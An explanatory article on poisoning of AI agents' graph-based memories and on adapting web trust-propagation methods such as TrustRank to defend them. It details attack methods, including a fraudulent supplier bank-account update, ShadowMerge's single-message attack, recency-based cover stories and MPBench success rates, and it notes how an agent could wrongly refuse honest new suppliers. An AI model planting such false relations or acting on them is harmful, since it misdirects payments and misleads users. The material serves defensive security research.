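# Trust propagation over knowledge graphs as a defense against agent memory poisoning

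## Agent memory as a graph, and its likeness to the web

Trust propagation methods judge items in a network by how they connect to items that someone has already checked. Computer scientists developed them for the web in the early 2000s, when spammers were building networks of pages to climb search rankings. A similar problem has since appeared in agent memory, the store that an AI agent writes to and reads from across sessions. Many of these memories are knowledge graphs, which record entities (people, firms, documents) and the relations between them. Several users, agents and tools may write to the same graph, and a single false relation can mislead the agent long after it was added. Trust propagation methods might help protect these graphs, though they were designed for web pages.

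An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a mailbox or a payment system. The model reads only its context window, the text it receives with each request, and keeps nothing between sessions unless other software stores it. Developers could paste the full history into every request, but that is slower and can be less accurate than supplying only the relevant parts. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on questions about long chat histories. Given a whole history of about 115,000 tokens (word fragments), the model got 60.2% of the questions right and took 29 seconds. Given about 1,600 tokens selected by a graph memory, it got 71.2% right in under three seconds. The accuracy gap may well have narrowed with newer models, but the speed gap has probably narrowed less.

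### From a message to a stored relation

Suppose a company runs an agent that pays its invoices. One of its suppliers is Alder Paper, and an accounts clerk tells the agent that Alder Paper takes payment at the account ending 4417. The memory software hands the message, with a few earlier ones for context, to a language model, which lists the entities it finds and then proposes relations between them. Out comes one relation:

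(Alder Paper, has bank account, account 4417)

A relation is a stored statement with three parts: an entity, a relation type and a value. It is also called a triple, or an edge because it is drawn as a line between two nodes in the graph. The clerk is a writer, meaning any user, agent or tool that can add to the memory.

The software then merges nodes that refer to the same thing. An email that the agent's mail tool fetches may call the same firm "Alder Paper Ltd", and without merging, the memory would hold two suppliers, each with some of the facts. To find matches, the software converts each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar names, and looks for existing nodes with similar embeddings. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that reuses an existing node if the similarity is above a set threshold. Rasmussen and colleagues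 add a keyword search and then have a language model decide whether the two names refer to the same thing. In both designs, anyone who writes about Alder Paper can add statements to the same node as the clerk.

Suppose the email says that Alder Paper has moved to the account ending 9902. The graph then holds two relations with the same entity and type but different values. Both designs use a language model to detect the contradiction, and both mark one relation as invalid while keeping it for the historical record. Zep invalidates the older one. This is correct when a supplier really has changed banks, but it also lets a fraudster replace the real account details, because the rule depends on when the claim was made, regardless of who made it.

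Weeks later a manager asks the agent to pay the June invoice from Alder Paper. The software matches the request to the Alder Paper node, called the query entity, and starts retrieval there. A busy supplier may have hundreds of relations, invoices and emails around its node, far more than the model should read for one payment, so an algorithm called the selector scores the candidates and passes on only the top few, often between five and twenty. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) calls anything the agent can read at this stage a record, which can be a passage, a conversation turn or an extracted fact. A common measure of a selector is recall@5, the share of the needed records that appear among the five it selects.

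In some systems, a relation is itself a record that the model reads as a line of text, such as "Alder Paper has bank account 9902", and a false relation does harm when the model reads it. In other systems, the model reads only the original passages, and relations help determine which ones. A false relation can then do harm without the model seeing it, by changing which passages the model reads.

### How three systems store and select

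Graphiti is the open-source engine behind Zep, a commercial memory service. It stores each incoming message whole, as an "episode", and derives entities and facts from it. Each fact is stored on an edge, with a pointer to the episode it came from. The edge also has two sets of dates because, as the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains, the time when something happened can differ from the time when the memory recorded it. To retrieve facts, Graphiti searches by meaning, by keyword and by following edges outward from a node, then reorders the results. One available ordering favours facts mentioned often in the conversation.

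Mem0 has changed how it uses graphs since 2025. That year, its graph version stored typed relations of the supplier kind and found them by exploring around the query entity and by comparing the question with the text of each relation. It scored about 2% higher overall than the plain version on LOCOMO, a test of memory for long conversations. Mem0 has since removed graph memory from its open-source release; codepointer dates the removal to 14 April 2026 in *Agent Memory Systems and Knowledge Graphs*. That release now only adds memories, so a new bank account would be stored beside the old one, and it ranks memories by a combination of meaning, keywords and shared entities. Mem0's hosted platform still builds a graph, but the graph links memories through shared entities instead of typed relations, and memories connected to an entity in the question rank higher. Fei and colleagues used an external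 graph database in their Mem0 experiments, which places those experiments with the older design.

Of the three systems, HippoRAG 2 relies most on the structure of the graph. It comes from academic work on retrieval and is described in *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025). A language model extracts relations from every passage, and the system adds "synonym" edges between phrases with similar embeddings. The passages are also nodes, each with an edge to every phrase it contains. For each question, the system finds the relations that match best, has a language model discard the irrelevant ones, and runs Personalized PageRank from the phrases that remain, with a light weight on the passages as well. The highest-scoring passages go to the model. Averaged over five question sets, this method reached a recall@5 of 78.2%, against 73.4% for the best method that compared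 embeddings alone.

### Several writers, and why a false relation lasts

Graph memories need protection because they rarely have a single careful writer. Fei and colleagues point out that in a recorded conversation, the other speaker's turns enter the same graph as the user's, and that in a multi-agent system, agents add their results to a common store and tools add what they fetch. Zep's *Context Graph overview* also describes graphs that no single user owns, such as one about a customer or a project. Excluding the other writers would remove information that users need. In one two-speaker memory that Fei and colleagues studied, more than half of a user's questions needed something the other speaker had said.

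Memory poisoning means placing content in an agent's memory so that later answers or actions go wrong. In the supplier example, a fraudster sends the email about account 9902, the mail tool works as intended and writes it to memory, and the agent pays the wrong party in June.

A malicious instruction in a web page can spoil the task during which the agent reads that page, but if the agent stores nothing, the text leaves the context window when the session ends, and the attack ends with it. A poisoned relation stays in memory until somebody removes or overrules it. It can affect every later question that touches the same entity, including questions from people who never saw the message that planted it, and that message may be weeks old by the time anyone is harmed. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to the loop in which an agent reads from memory, acts and writes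 back. Its attack, which needs only an ordinary user account, succeeded against Mem0 in 93.8% of cases on average.

Provenance, the record of who wrote an item and what it was derived from, helps trace such damage, but according to Zep's documentation it "does not guarantee that a source or a derived fact is correct." A person or an algorithm still has to decide which sources to believe.

### PageRank as a random walk

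Search engines faced that decision for billions of pages, and they could use the links between pages to make it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, published PageRank with colleagues in 1998. In PageRank, a page is important if other important pages link to it. A random walk makes this circular-sounding definition precise.

Imagine a surfer who starts on some page. At each step the surfer either follows one of the links on the current page, chosen at random, or gives up and jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. Let c be the continuation probability, the chance of following a link, so that 1 − c is the restart probability. The PageRank of a page is the share of steps that the surfer spends there in the long run. In the form that Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give,

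r(p) = c · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − c) · 1/N

Here r(p) is the score of page p, the sum runs over the pages q that link to p, ω(q) is the number of links leaving q, and N is the number of pages. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page receives the same small amount from restarts. A computer can start from any set of scores and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores converge.

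Between restarts, the surfer follows an average of c/(1 − c) links. That is between five and six links at c = 0.85, a commonly used value for the web, and one link at c = 0.5, the value in HippoRAG 2. The notation varies between papers, as Gyöngyi and colleagues use α for the continuation probability, while Fei and colleagues use it for the restart probability.

Personalized PageRank changes only the last term. The surfer no longer restarts anywhere on the web but at nodes from a chosen set, with chosen weights:

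r(p) = c · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − c) · d(p)

The weights d(p) are zero or positive and add up to one. A node outside the chosen set has d(p) = 0, so all of its score comes through links. Scores now measure closeness to the restart nodes. A node is close if many short paths lead to it from them and those paths do not pass through nodes with many other links.

### The same graph from three starting points

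The meaning of such a score depends on where the walk restarts. The supplier example is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the graph also has a node for each source, as in HippoRAG 2. One source is the company's vendor file, which mentions Alder Paper and account 4417. The other is the fraudulent email, which mentions Alder Paper and account 9902. Each source is linked to the two things it mentions, and Alder Paper is linked to each account. If the walk can cross every link in both directions and c = 0.5, the scores are as follows:

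| Restart at | Alder Paper | Vendor file | Account 4417 | Email | Account 9902 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five nodes equally | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Alder Paper | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Vendor file | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The second row shows the scores a retrieval system computes when somebody asks about Alder Paper. The true and false accounts score the same, as they should, because they are equally relevant to the question. For the third row, suppose an auditor has checked the vendor file. The true account now scores five times as high as the false one.

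Alder Paper, in the second row, is a query entity. The vendor file, in the third, is a trust seed, which is a source or node that somebody has checked and from which trust spreads. The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is the same and both are called "seeds", the first in papers on retrieval and the second in papers on web spam. A high score from a query entity means that a node is related to the question. Only scores from a trust seed are evidence of reliability, and they depend on the auditor's judgement. If the auditor had approved the email by mistake, the last row would favour the fraudster by the same five to one.

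The false account also keeps 0.03 of leaked trust, which is trust that reaches attacker-controlled nodes through links from honest ones. This trust flows from the vendor file to Alder Paper, and from there to anything anyone has attached to Alder Paper.

### Link farms, and the question for memory

Once rankings brought in visitors and money, people began to manufacture links. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe one technique, which is to create many bogus pages that all link to a single target. Such a group of pages is called a link farm. It works against ordinary PageRank because pages are very easy to make and the surfer restarts at every page with equal probability, so each new page, however worthless, receives a few visits and passes most of them to the target. TrustRank is based on the idea of restarting only at reviewed sites. The farm then receives only the visits that arrive through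 links from outside it.

An agent memory that accepts entities and relations from many writers is vulnerable to the same tactic. A fraudster could send ten emails about account 9902 from ten invented senders, and a selector that favors entities with many mentions or connections might well rank the false account first.

A web link does carry some information about trust, because the owner of the page chose to put it there. But the sender of the email, not anyone at Alder Paper, created the edge from Alder Paper to account 9902. Many other edges in a memory graph record only that two phrases have similar embeddings. These make up about 1.13 million of the 1.40 million edges in the graph that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built from one collection of 11,656 passages. Similarity is the only basis for passing trust across such an edge. Can scores that spread through edges like these still show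 which stored relations to believe, when attackers can add edges of their own?

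## How a false relation enters a shared memory and reaches the agent

In the supplier example, a single email put the false account 9902 into the company's memory beside the true one. The attack works only if the memory software turns the email into a relation and attaches it to the right supplier, and the selector picks that relation when a manager asks for a payment. Attacks written for plain-text memories often fail at one of these steps, but newer attacks aimed at graphs usually succeed.

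### How text gets into memory

The first attacks on agent memory targeted plain-text stores. AgentPoison (2024) planted records that the agent would retrieve when a request contained a trigger. The attack required direct access to the memory, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026). MINJA (2025) needed only the ability to send the agent queries, which led the agent to write the harmful records itself.

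Dash and colleagues consider an attacker with neither kind of access, who can only place content where the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a file. They identify four ways such content can enter long-term memory. The agent may obey an instruction to remember something. It may follow a policy in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to save whatever seems useful. It may store a summary of the conversation when the context window fills up or a session ends. Finally, it may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The email about account 9902 would probably enter through the system prompt's policy, since it contains no command and looks like something a payment agent should remember.

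Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. It measures how often the malicious content gets into memory and, when it does, how often it affects the agent's behavior in a later session. The two agents tested, OpenClaw and HERMES, gave very different results:

| What the attack relies on | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later effect |
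|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition, which a summary treats as importance | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| A made-up record of past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A task that the agent turns into a procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

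The plausible false fact most closely resembles a false relation. HERMES stored it about eight times as often as OpenClaw, which Dash and colleagues attribute to a more permissive policy on what to save. Filters that look for malicious instructions offer limited protection. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of the attacks with visible signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those without such signs. All these results come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the study excludes memories that several users share, so it shows how false content gets stored but not how it passes from one user to another.

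### Extraction, merging and retrieval

In a graph memory, getting text stored is only the beginning. Luo and colleagues divide the rest of the path into three steps.

The first is extraction, which fails if the text contains no relation. For example, a command to ignore earlier instructions names no entity, so there may be nothing to extract.

The second step is to merge matching entities and relation types. The software has to treat "now takes payment at" as the same relation as "has bank account". If it creates a second supplier node instead, or files the account under a vague type such as "mentions", the false account never competes with the true one.

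The third step is retrieval, where the false relation must rank among the few records selected. An attack works only if all three steps succeed. If each succeeded 80% of the time, the false relation would reach the model only about half the time.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a malicious instruction is stored in an agent's memory and later retrieved. Yang and colleagues added the instruction to one tool result in the agent's first session, then followed the agent through later tasks. Graphiti kept some trace of the instruction in 98% of runs but returned it in only 33% of later sessions. A-MEM, which stores linked notes, returned it in 90%. The difference is probably because Graphiti answers queries with extracted facts instead of the episodes it stores. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the episode contained the instruction word for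 word, but the retrieved facts omitted it. In a harder test, with about 50 earlier conversations already in memory and tasks from several domains, Graphiti's retrieval rate was 5%, even though the attack text had been optimized against Graphiti.

These figures may make graph memory look safer than it is, because the planted text was an instruction and extraction is meant to discard anything that is not a fact. False bank account details take the form of a fact, so they should survive extraction more often.

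### Attacks on graphs built from documents

GraphRAG systems build a graph from a document collection and use it to find material for a model's answers. An attacker can plant documents in that collection, for instance by putting them on web pages that the system's crawler will collect. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports that the graph makes simple poisoning less effective than it is against ordinary text retrieval.

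Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, examined why several kinds of attack often fail against graph-based retrieval. Swapping words for near-synonyms rarely confuses a large language model, and injected commands contain nothing for the extractor to store. Texts written to resemble the victim's question do produce some relations, but these tend to form small clusters that have few links to the rest of the graph and rank low. PoisonedRAG, which uses such texts, succeeded 80% of the time against ordinary text retrieval, but its average success against three graph systems ranged from 11% to 46%, depending on the system and search mode.

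KEPo, their own attack, presents the false claim as the latest stage in the history of a true one. This connects it to the existing graph and gives the model a reason to prefer it. KEPo succeeded 32% to 72% of the time on the same graph systems, including 62% on HippoRAG 2, where PoisonedRAG reached 46%. KEPo did worst against a search mode that ranks whole clusters of the graph by their summaries, because a small amount of planted text seldom dominates a summary.

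GRAGPoison, the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire*, also relies on recency. It targets relations that many questions depend on, so that one false relation can spoil many answers, and adds other relations to support it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that the most influential part of the attack's cover story was the claim that the false relation was newer. Zep also uses recency to resolve conflicts between relations. The same study cites evidence that changing only a few words in a source text can alter the extracted graph enough to mislead later answers.

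Attackers can also corrupt a graph's logical connections. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *LogicPoison* and argue that the security of GraphRAG depends on the integrity of the graph's structure.

### ShadowMerge: one message from an ordinary account

Luo and colleagues designed the ShadowMerge attack to pass all three steps in an agent memory that many users share. The attacker has an ordinary user account and sends one message, but needs a good idea of what the victim will ask. They cannot inspect or edit the graph, or access another user's session.

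The attack exploits a conflict like the one between accounts 4417 and 9902. The false relation has the same entity and relation type as a true one but a different value, so a question that retrieves the true relation is likely to retrieve the false one too. Mem0's published design checks for contradictions, but Luo and colleagues write that current graph memories leave such conflicts unresolved. The model then receives both values and has to choose between them.

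They tested the attack on Mem0's graph memory with three public datasets covering medical research questions (PubMedQA), product choices (WebShop) and risky tool-use tasks such as bank transfers (ToolEmu). Each of the 113 experiments began with 20 interactions on other subjects, one truthful interaction about the target entity and one message from the attacker. The agent then answered five questions related to the target and ten unrelated ones. For comparison, they adapted two earlier attacks to the same conditions and tried simply stating the false claim. The table gives the share of target questions on which the agent produced the attacker's answer.

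| Attack | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| GRAGPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

ShadowMerge beat the best alternative by 50.3 percentage points. The widest gap between them was at retrieval. The selector returned ShadowMerge's false relation for 95% of target questions, against 58% for GRAGPoison, and usually ranked it first. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 98.4% without an attack to 97.3% with one, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. The comparison slightly disadvantages MINJA, which originally built up its effect over several steps but here was limited to one message.

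The attack also works with Graphiti. On a smaller set of ToolEmu cases, it succeeded 80% of the time with Graphiti, against 92% with Mem0. Graphiti extracted the false relation every time but failed to merge it in a fifth of cases. Doubling the background interactions to 40 made little difference, but those interactions concerned other entities, and only one truthful interaction concerned the target. In a real company's memory, a supplier paid every month for years might have dozens of records confirming its account, and the experiments do not show whether the attack would succeed against that much competing evidence.

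Luo and colleagues tested only one defense, in which a language model rephrased the attacker's message before the memory stored it. The attack's average success rate was still 91.3% on the cases they used. It fell by ten points on WebShop but rose slightly on the other two datasets. This makes sense because a faithful paraphrase keeps the entity, the relation type and the false value. They suggest, but did not test, defenses that consider who wrote a relation, whether that writer has authority over the subject, and whether other users should see an unresolved conflict.

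### Whether the model believes what it retrieves

The attack could still fail after a false relation reaches the model if the model doubts it. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this last stage separately in *Oracle Poisoning*. Their attacker writes directly to a graph database, which skips extraction and merging. The graph has about 42 million nodes and describes a company's software, and agents query it to answer questions about the code.

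In the main test, the false data described a nonexistent function that makes user input safe before it reaches a database. The agent had to say whether the code was protected against SQL injection, an attack that puts database commands into user input. The test put this question to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 30 times each. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. A stricter reading would count six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as mixed, which lowers its acceptance rate to 80% and leaves the other eight models at 100%.

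When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis of the code's security rather than asking the direct question, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues explain that the models hedged because an open-ended question invites analysis instead of a verdict, so the lower rates do not show that the models had spotted the fake. An agent that needs an account number to pay an invoice has little room to hedge, so its situation seems closer to the direct question.

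Acceptance also depended on how convincing the fake was. The same three models never accepted one with a suspicious name, accepted one with minor inconsistencies 15% to 32% of the time, and always accepted one that followed the usual naming conventions. They also mostly refused to copy plainly insecure code, regardless of what was recorded about it in the graph. In these cases, the models were responding to signs of a problem in the content itself. A false account number has almost no such signs because it looks like any other account number.

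Telling models to be careful did not solve the problem. A system prompt that told them to verify every tool result had no measurable effect. A follow-up request to review the evidence critically did raise doubts, but each of three models doubted clean data exactly as often as poisoned data (100%, 97% and 73% of the time). A second source worked much better. When agents could also search the real source code, where the function was missing, acceptance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, though with only ten trials per model. For Alder Paper, the vendor file could serve as the second source, provided the agent can consult it and the attacker cannot change it.

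Making the graph read-only for agents blocks the direct attack completely, but a memory that agents can't write to would no longer serve its purpose.

### What a relation-level score would have to tell apart

A trust score for each entity would not protect the payment to Alder Paper, because the supplier is genuine and both accounts are attached to the same node. Each relation needs its own score, and that score has to distinguish between two relations that may differ only in value, date and source.

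The hardest case is probably telling a false update from a real one. An honest notice from Alder Paper would produce a relation with the same entity and type as the fraudster's and a similarly recent date, and it would also conflict with account 4417. Always preferring the older account would stop the fraud, but it would also send money to a closed account after a real move. The two notices differ in who wrote them and whether anyone independent confirms them.

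If the score only counted confirmations, it would be vulnerable to the tactics of link farms. GRAGPoison adds relations that support its false relation, and repetition was the most reliable way to get content into HERMES. A useful score also needs some evidence of which writers are independent.

A language model can also misread a reliable document and extract a relation that the document never stated, so a good source does not guarantee a true relation. The trust score would have to allow for extraction errors as well as dishonest writers.

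A defense can also check relations against one another instead of scoring their sources. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) splits a question into smaller ones, looks for inconsistencies at each step and removes the relations that seem compromised. The paper reports that this recovers much of the accuracy lost to poisoning. The method should work best when a false relation conflicts with several others. If the only conflict is between accounts 4417 and 9902, the check shows that one of them is wrong or out of date, but not which.

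## Spreading trust outward from reviewed sources

To find out whether account 4417 or 9902 is right, somebody has to check a separate source, such as the vendor file, and a careful check takes time. Gyöngyi and colleagues designed TrustRank so that a few such checks could inform the ranking of millions of websites. The calculation is easy to apply to agent memory, but the assumption behind it may not hold there.

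### The human check and the assumption about links

In 2004, search companies employed people to find spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues model such a reviewer as a function, called an oracle, that returns 1 for a good page and 0 for a bad one. Each call is slow. In their experiment, the reviewer had to read many pages of each site, and the sites it linked to, looking for signs of intent to deceive search engines. A reviewer can therefore check only a small sample, and an algorithm has to infer the rest from links.

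The inference depends on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Someone who builds a useful page has little reason to send readers to spam. Spammers, however, often link to good pages. Trust can therefore pass from a good page to the pages it links to, but a page gains no trust by linking to a good one.

Recent research on news sites gives some support for this. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) shows that reliable and unreliable sites mostly form separate clusters in the graph of links. The pattern is weaker for copied stories. In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025), 60% of the stories that reliable sites took from elsewhere came from other reliable sites, and 40% came from sites of mixed or low reliability.

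Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two ways spammers get links from good pages. They post links on unmoderated message boards, or they set up a "honey pot", a page that offers something useful, such as copied software documentation, but also contains hidden links to spam. The message board is the closer parallel to agent memory because outsiders write the links there.

### Trust that fades and divides

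Some links from good pages lead to spam, so trust should weaken as it spreads. Gyöngyi and colleagues consider two ways to weaken it.

The first, dampening, multiplies trust by a constant below 1 at every link. If the constant is 0.85, a page one link from a seed gets 0.85 and a page two links away gets 0.72. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar rule for people, in which A's trust in C is A's trust in B multiplied by B's trust in C.

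The second, splitting, divides a page's trust equally among its outgoing links. The reasoning is that people choose links less carefully when they add many, so one of three links deserves more trust than one of three hundred. A page's trust is the sum of the shares it receives. If one seed with two links and another with three both link to the same page, that page gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

TrustRank uses both dampening and splitting. Dampening reduces trust more when the continuation probability, c, is lower. Five links from a seed, it leaves 44% of the trust at c = 0.85 but 3% at c = 0.5, the value in HippoRAG 2. Splitting reduces both figures further.

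### A web of seven pages

Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate the method with a web of seven pages. Pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. The links are 1→2, 2→3, 2→4, 3→2, 4→5, 5→6, 5→7 and 6→3. Only the link from page 4 to page 5 goes from a good page to a spam page.

Suppose the reviewer has time for three pages and picks 1, 3 and 6 at random. Pages 1 and 3 score 1, page 6 scores 0, and the other four score 1/2 because the reviewer hasn't checked them. Every unchecked page within M links of a good seed then gets a score of 1, as long as the path avoids pages the reviewer found bad.

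Gyöngyi and colleagues grade the results by pairwise orderedness, the share of page pairs that the scores put in an acceptable order. A pair counts as wrong if a bad page scores at least as high as a good one. Seven pages make 21 pairs, and only the 12 pairs with one good page and one bad page can be wrong.

| Trust reaches | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Page 5 (bad) | Page 6 (bad) | Page 7 (bad) | Pairwise orderedness |
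|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked pages only | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 17/21 |
| One link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 19/21 |
| Two links | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three links | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 17/21 |

At first, pages 2 and 4 tie with spam pages 5 and 7, which makes four wrong pairs. Propagating trust across one link breaks page 2's ties, and a second link breaks page 4's, so every pair is then in order. At three links, trust passes from page 4 to page 5, which then ties with all four good pages, and the score falls back to where it started. One bad link undoes the gain because this version gives a page three links from a seed as much trust as the seed itself.

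### Choosing the seeds and running the algorithm

Trust spreads outward along links, so a seed is useful if many pages can be reached from it in a few steps. Choosing seeds at random can waste the reviewer's time on ones that reach few pages. Finding the set of seeds that reaches the most pages is computationally intractable on a large graph, so Gyöngyi and colleagues approximate it with inverse PageRank, which reverses every link and runs ordinary PageRank. A page scores highly if it links to many pages that themselves link to many pages.

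They also considered picking pages with high ordinary PageRank, since searchers see those pages. This may identify fewer good pages but more important ones. On synthetic webs, inverse PageRank did slightly better.

In the seven-page example, inverse PageRank puts pages 2, 4 and 5 at the top. The reviewer checks them and finds that 2 and 4 are good and 5 is spam. Pages 2 and 4 become the trust seeds, with a restart weight of 1/2 each. The trust score t is the Personalized PageRank score that results, computed in 20 rounds with c = 0.85. Page 4, for example, receives half of page 2's score, dampened by c, and half of the restarts:

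t(4) = c · t(2)/2 + (1 − c) · 1/2 = 0.85 · 0.18/2 + 0.15 · 1/2 = 0.15

Page 4 has only one outgoing link, so it passes 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13 to page 5.

| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Page 5 (bad) | Page 6 (bad) | Page 7 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse PageRank | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| TrustRank | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

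The two seeds score highest and two of the spam pages score low, but spam page 5 outranks good page 3, and good page 1 scores below all the spam because nothing links to it. That puts four pairs in the wrong order, so the result is again 17/21. The example is harsh because it has only eight links and one of them is bad.

The reviewer had already found page 5 to be spam, but the final algorithm uses that verdict only to keep the page from being a seed. Page 5 can still receive trust from page 4 and pass it on to pages 6 and 7. Other methods use such verdicts to spread distrust back from known spam.

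### The test on 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on all the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They grouped these several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and treated each site as one node.

Selecting seeds took more human judgement than one would expect from the algorithm. Many of the sites with the highest inverse PageRank were spam, because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large human-edited list of websites, and so had huge numbers of outgoing links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They reviewed the first 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178. Each seed had to be free of spam and controlled by a clearly identifiable authority, such as a university, a company or a government body. The researchers expected sites with such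 an authority to stay good for longer.

To evaluate TrustRank, they ranked all the sites by PageRank and cut the ranking into 20 bands, each holding 5% of the total PageRank score. The top band had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They examined 50 random sites from each band, 1,000 in all, which brought the total checked by hand to over 2,000. Of the 1,000, 748 were usable, including 135 spam sites. They then cut the TrustRank ranking into 20 bands with the same numbers of sites as the PageRank bands.

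Under PageRank, almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second band were spam, and the share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth bands. Under TrustRank, the top five bands had almost no spam. TrustRank moved spam sites from PageRank's second band down seven bands on average, while good sites mostly kept their places.

TrustRank separated good sites from spam much less well further down the ranking. Its top ten bands held 55% of the good sites in the sample but also about 40% of the spam. In the eleventh band, 31% of the sites were spam. The method is good at keeping spam out of the first results, which matters most for a search engine, but considerably worse at judging an arbitrary site.

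The first author made all the judgements himself, after watching search-engine staff at work, so another reviewer might have classified some sites differently. The test also does not show how well TrustRank resists evasion, because the 2003 crawl predates the algorithm's publication and spammers had no reason yet to design their sites around it.

### What the score means

Ideally, a trust score would be the probability that a page is good. If 100 pages each scored 0.7, a reviewer would find about 70 of them good. Gyöngyi and colleagues think this is very hard to achieve, so they settle for weaker properties. One is ordering, where a page with a lower score is less likely to be good. Another is a threshold above which every page is good and below which the score doesn't show whether a page is good.

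TrustRank's scores are useful mainly for ranking pages. Page 2 in the example is a checked, good page, and it scores 0.18. That score depends on how many seeds share the restart weight and how many links divide the trust, so adding seeds elsewhere would lower it. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) estimates the reliability of news sites from hyperlinks and a set of known sources. Its standard is slightly higher, because scores must put sources in the right order and also be above zero if, and only if, the source is reliable.

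A trust ranking helps the payment agent choose between the two accounts when memory holds both. It helps less when memory holds only account 9902, because the agent then has to decide whether to pay at all, and the score comes with no threshold for enough trust to pay.

The reviewer also rated a site "good" based only on whether it was trying to deceive search engines, not on whether its content was true or useful, so a reputable site can still publish a false statement. The sites rated "good" included 13 advertising sites with no useful content.

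A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. More than 13 million of the AltaVista sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero unless the researchers had made them seeds. Some were spam and some were honest sites that nobody had linked to, and TrustRank could not distinguish between them. Search engines could tolerate this because unlinked sites rank low anyway. Pages with incoming links can also receive no trust. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison used 194,000 seed pages on a crawl of 65 million, and trust still failed to reach about 80% of the pages.

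An agent's memory would have many such nodes, and some would be important. For example, a new supplier's first notice has no history and may not be linked to anything a person has checked. If the agent treats a score of zero as a sign of fraud, it will refuse to pay honest new suppliers.

### When some topics have more seeds than others

Wu and colleagues noticed that TrustRank favors the subjects its seeds cover. If the reviewer has approved many sports sites but only a few on image processing, a spammer who gets a link from one sports site may outrank honest pages on image processing.

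The bias follows from the formula. The score is linear in the restart weights, so running TrustRank on all the seeds gives the same result as running it on each topic separately and averaging, with each topic weighted by its number of seeds:

t(p) = Σ (mᵢ/m) · tᵢ(p)

Here mᵢ is the number of seeds in topic i, m is the total number of seeds, and tᵢ(p) is the score of page p when only the seeds of topic i count. Topical TrustRank drops the weights and adds the topic scores. In a small example with three seeds, ordinary TrustRank gives 0.060 to a page one link from the only seed in its topic, and 0.085 to a page two links from any seed. Adding the topic scores gives these pages 0.173 and 0.152 respectively, which reverses their order.

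Wu and colleagues tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites, with 20,005 seeds taken from a web directory with 20 topics. A Swiss search engine supplied a list of 3,589 known spam sites. The top ten of 20 score bands contained the following numbers of them:

| Ranking | Known spam sites in the top ten bands |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with finer topics and with seeds filtered and weighted by quality | 33 |

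Dividing the seeds at random into groups of the same sizes left between 46 and 74 spam sites, with an average of 55. Random groups therefore help slightly on average, but most of the improvement comes from the topics themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the change also ranks spam higher when it has got into a small topic.

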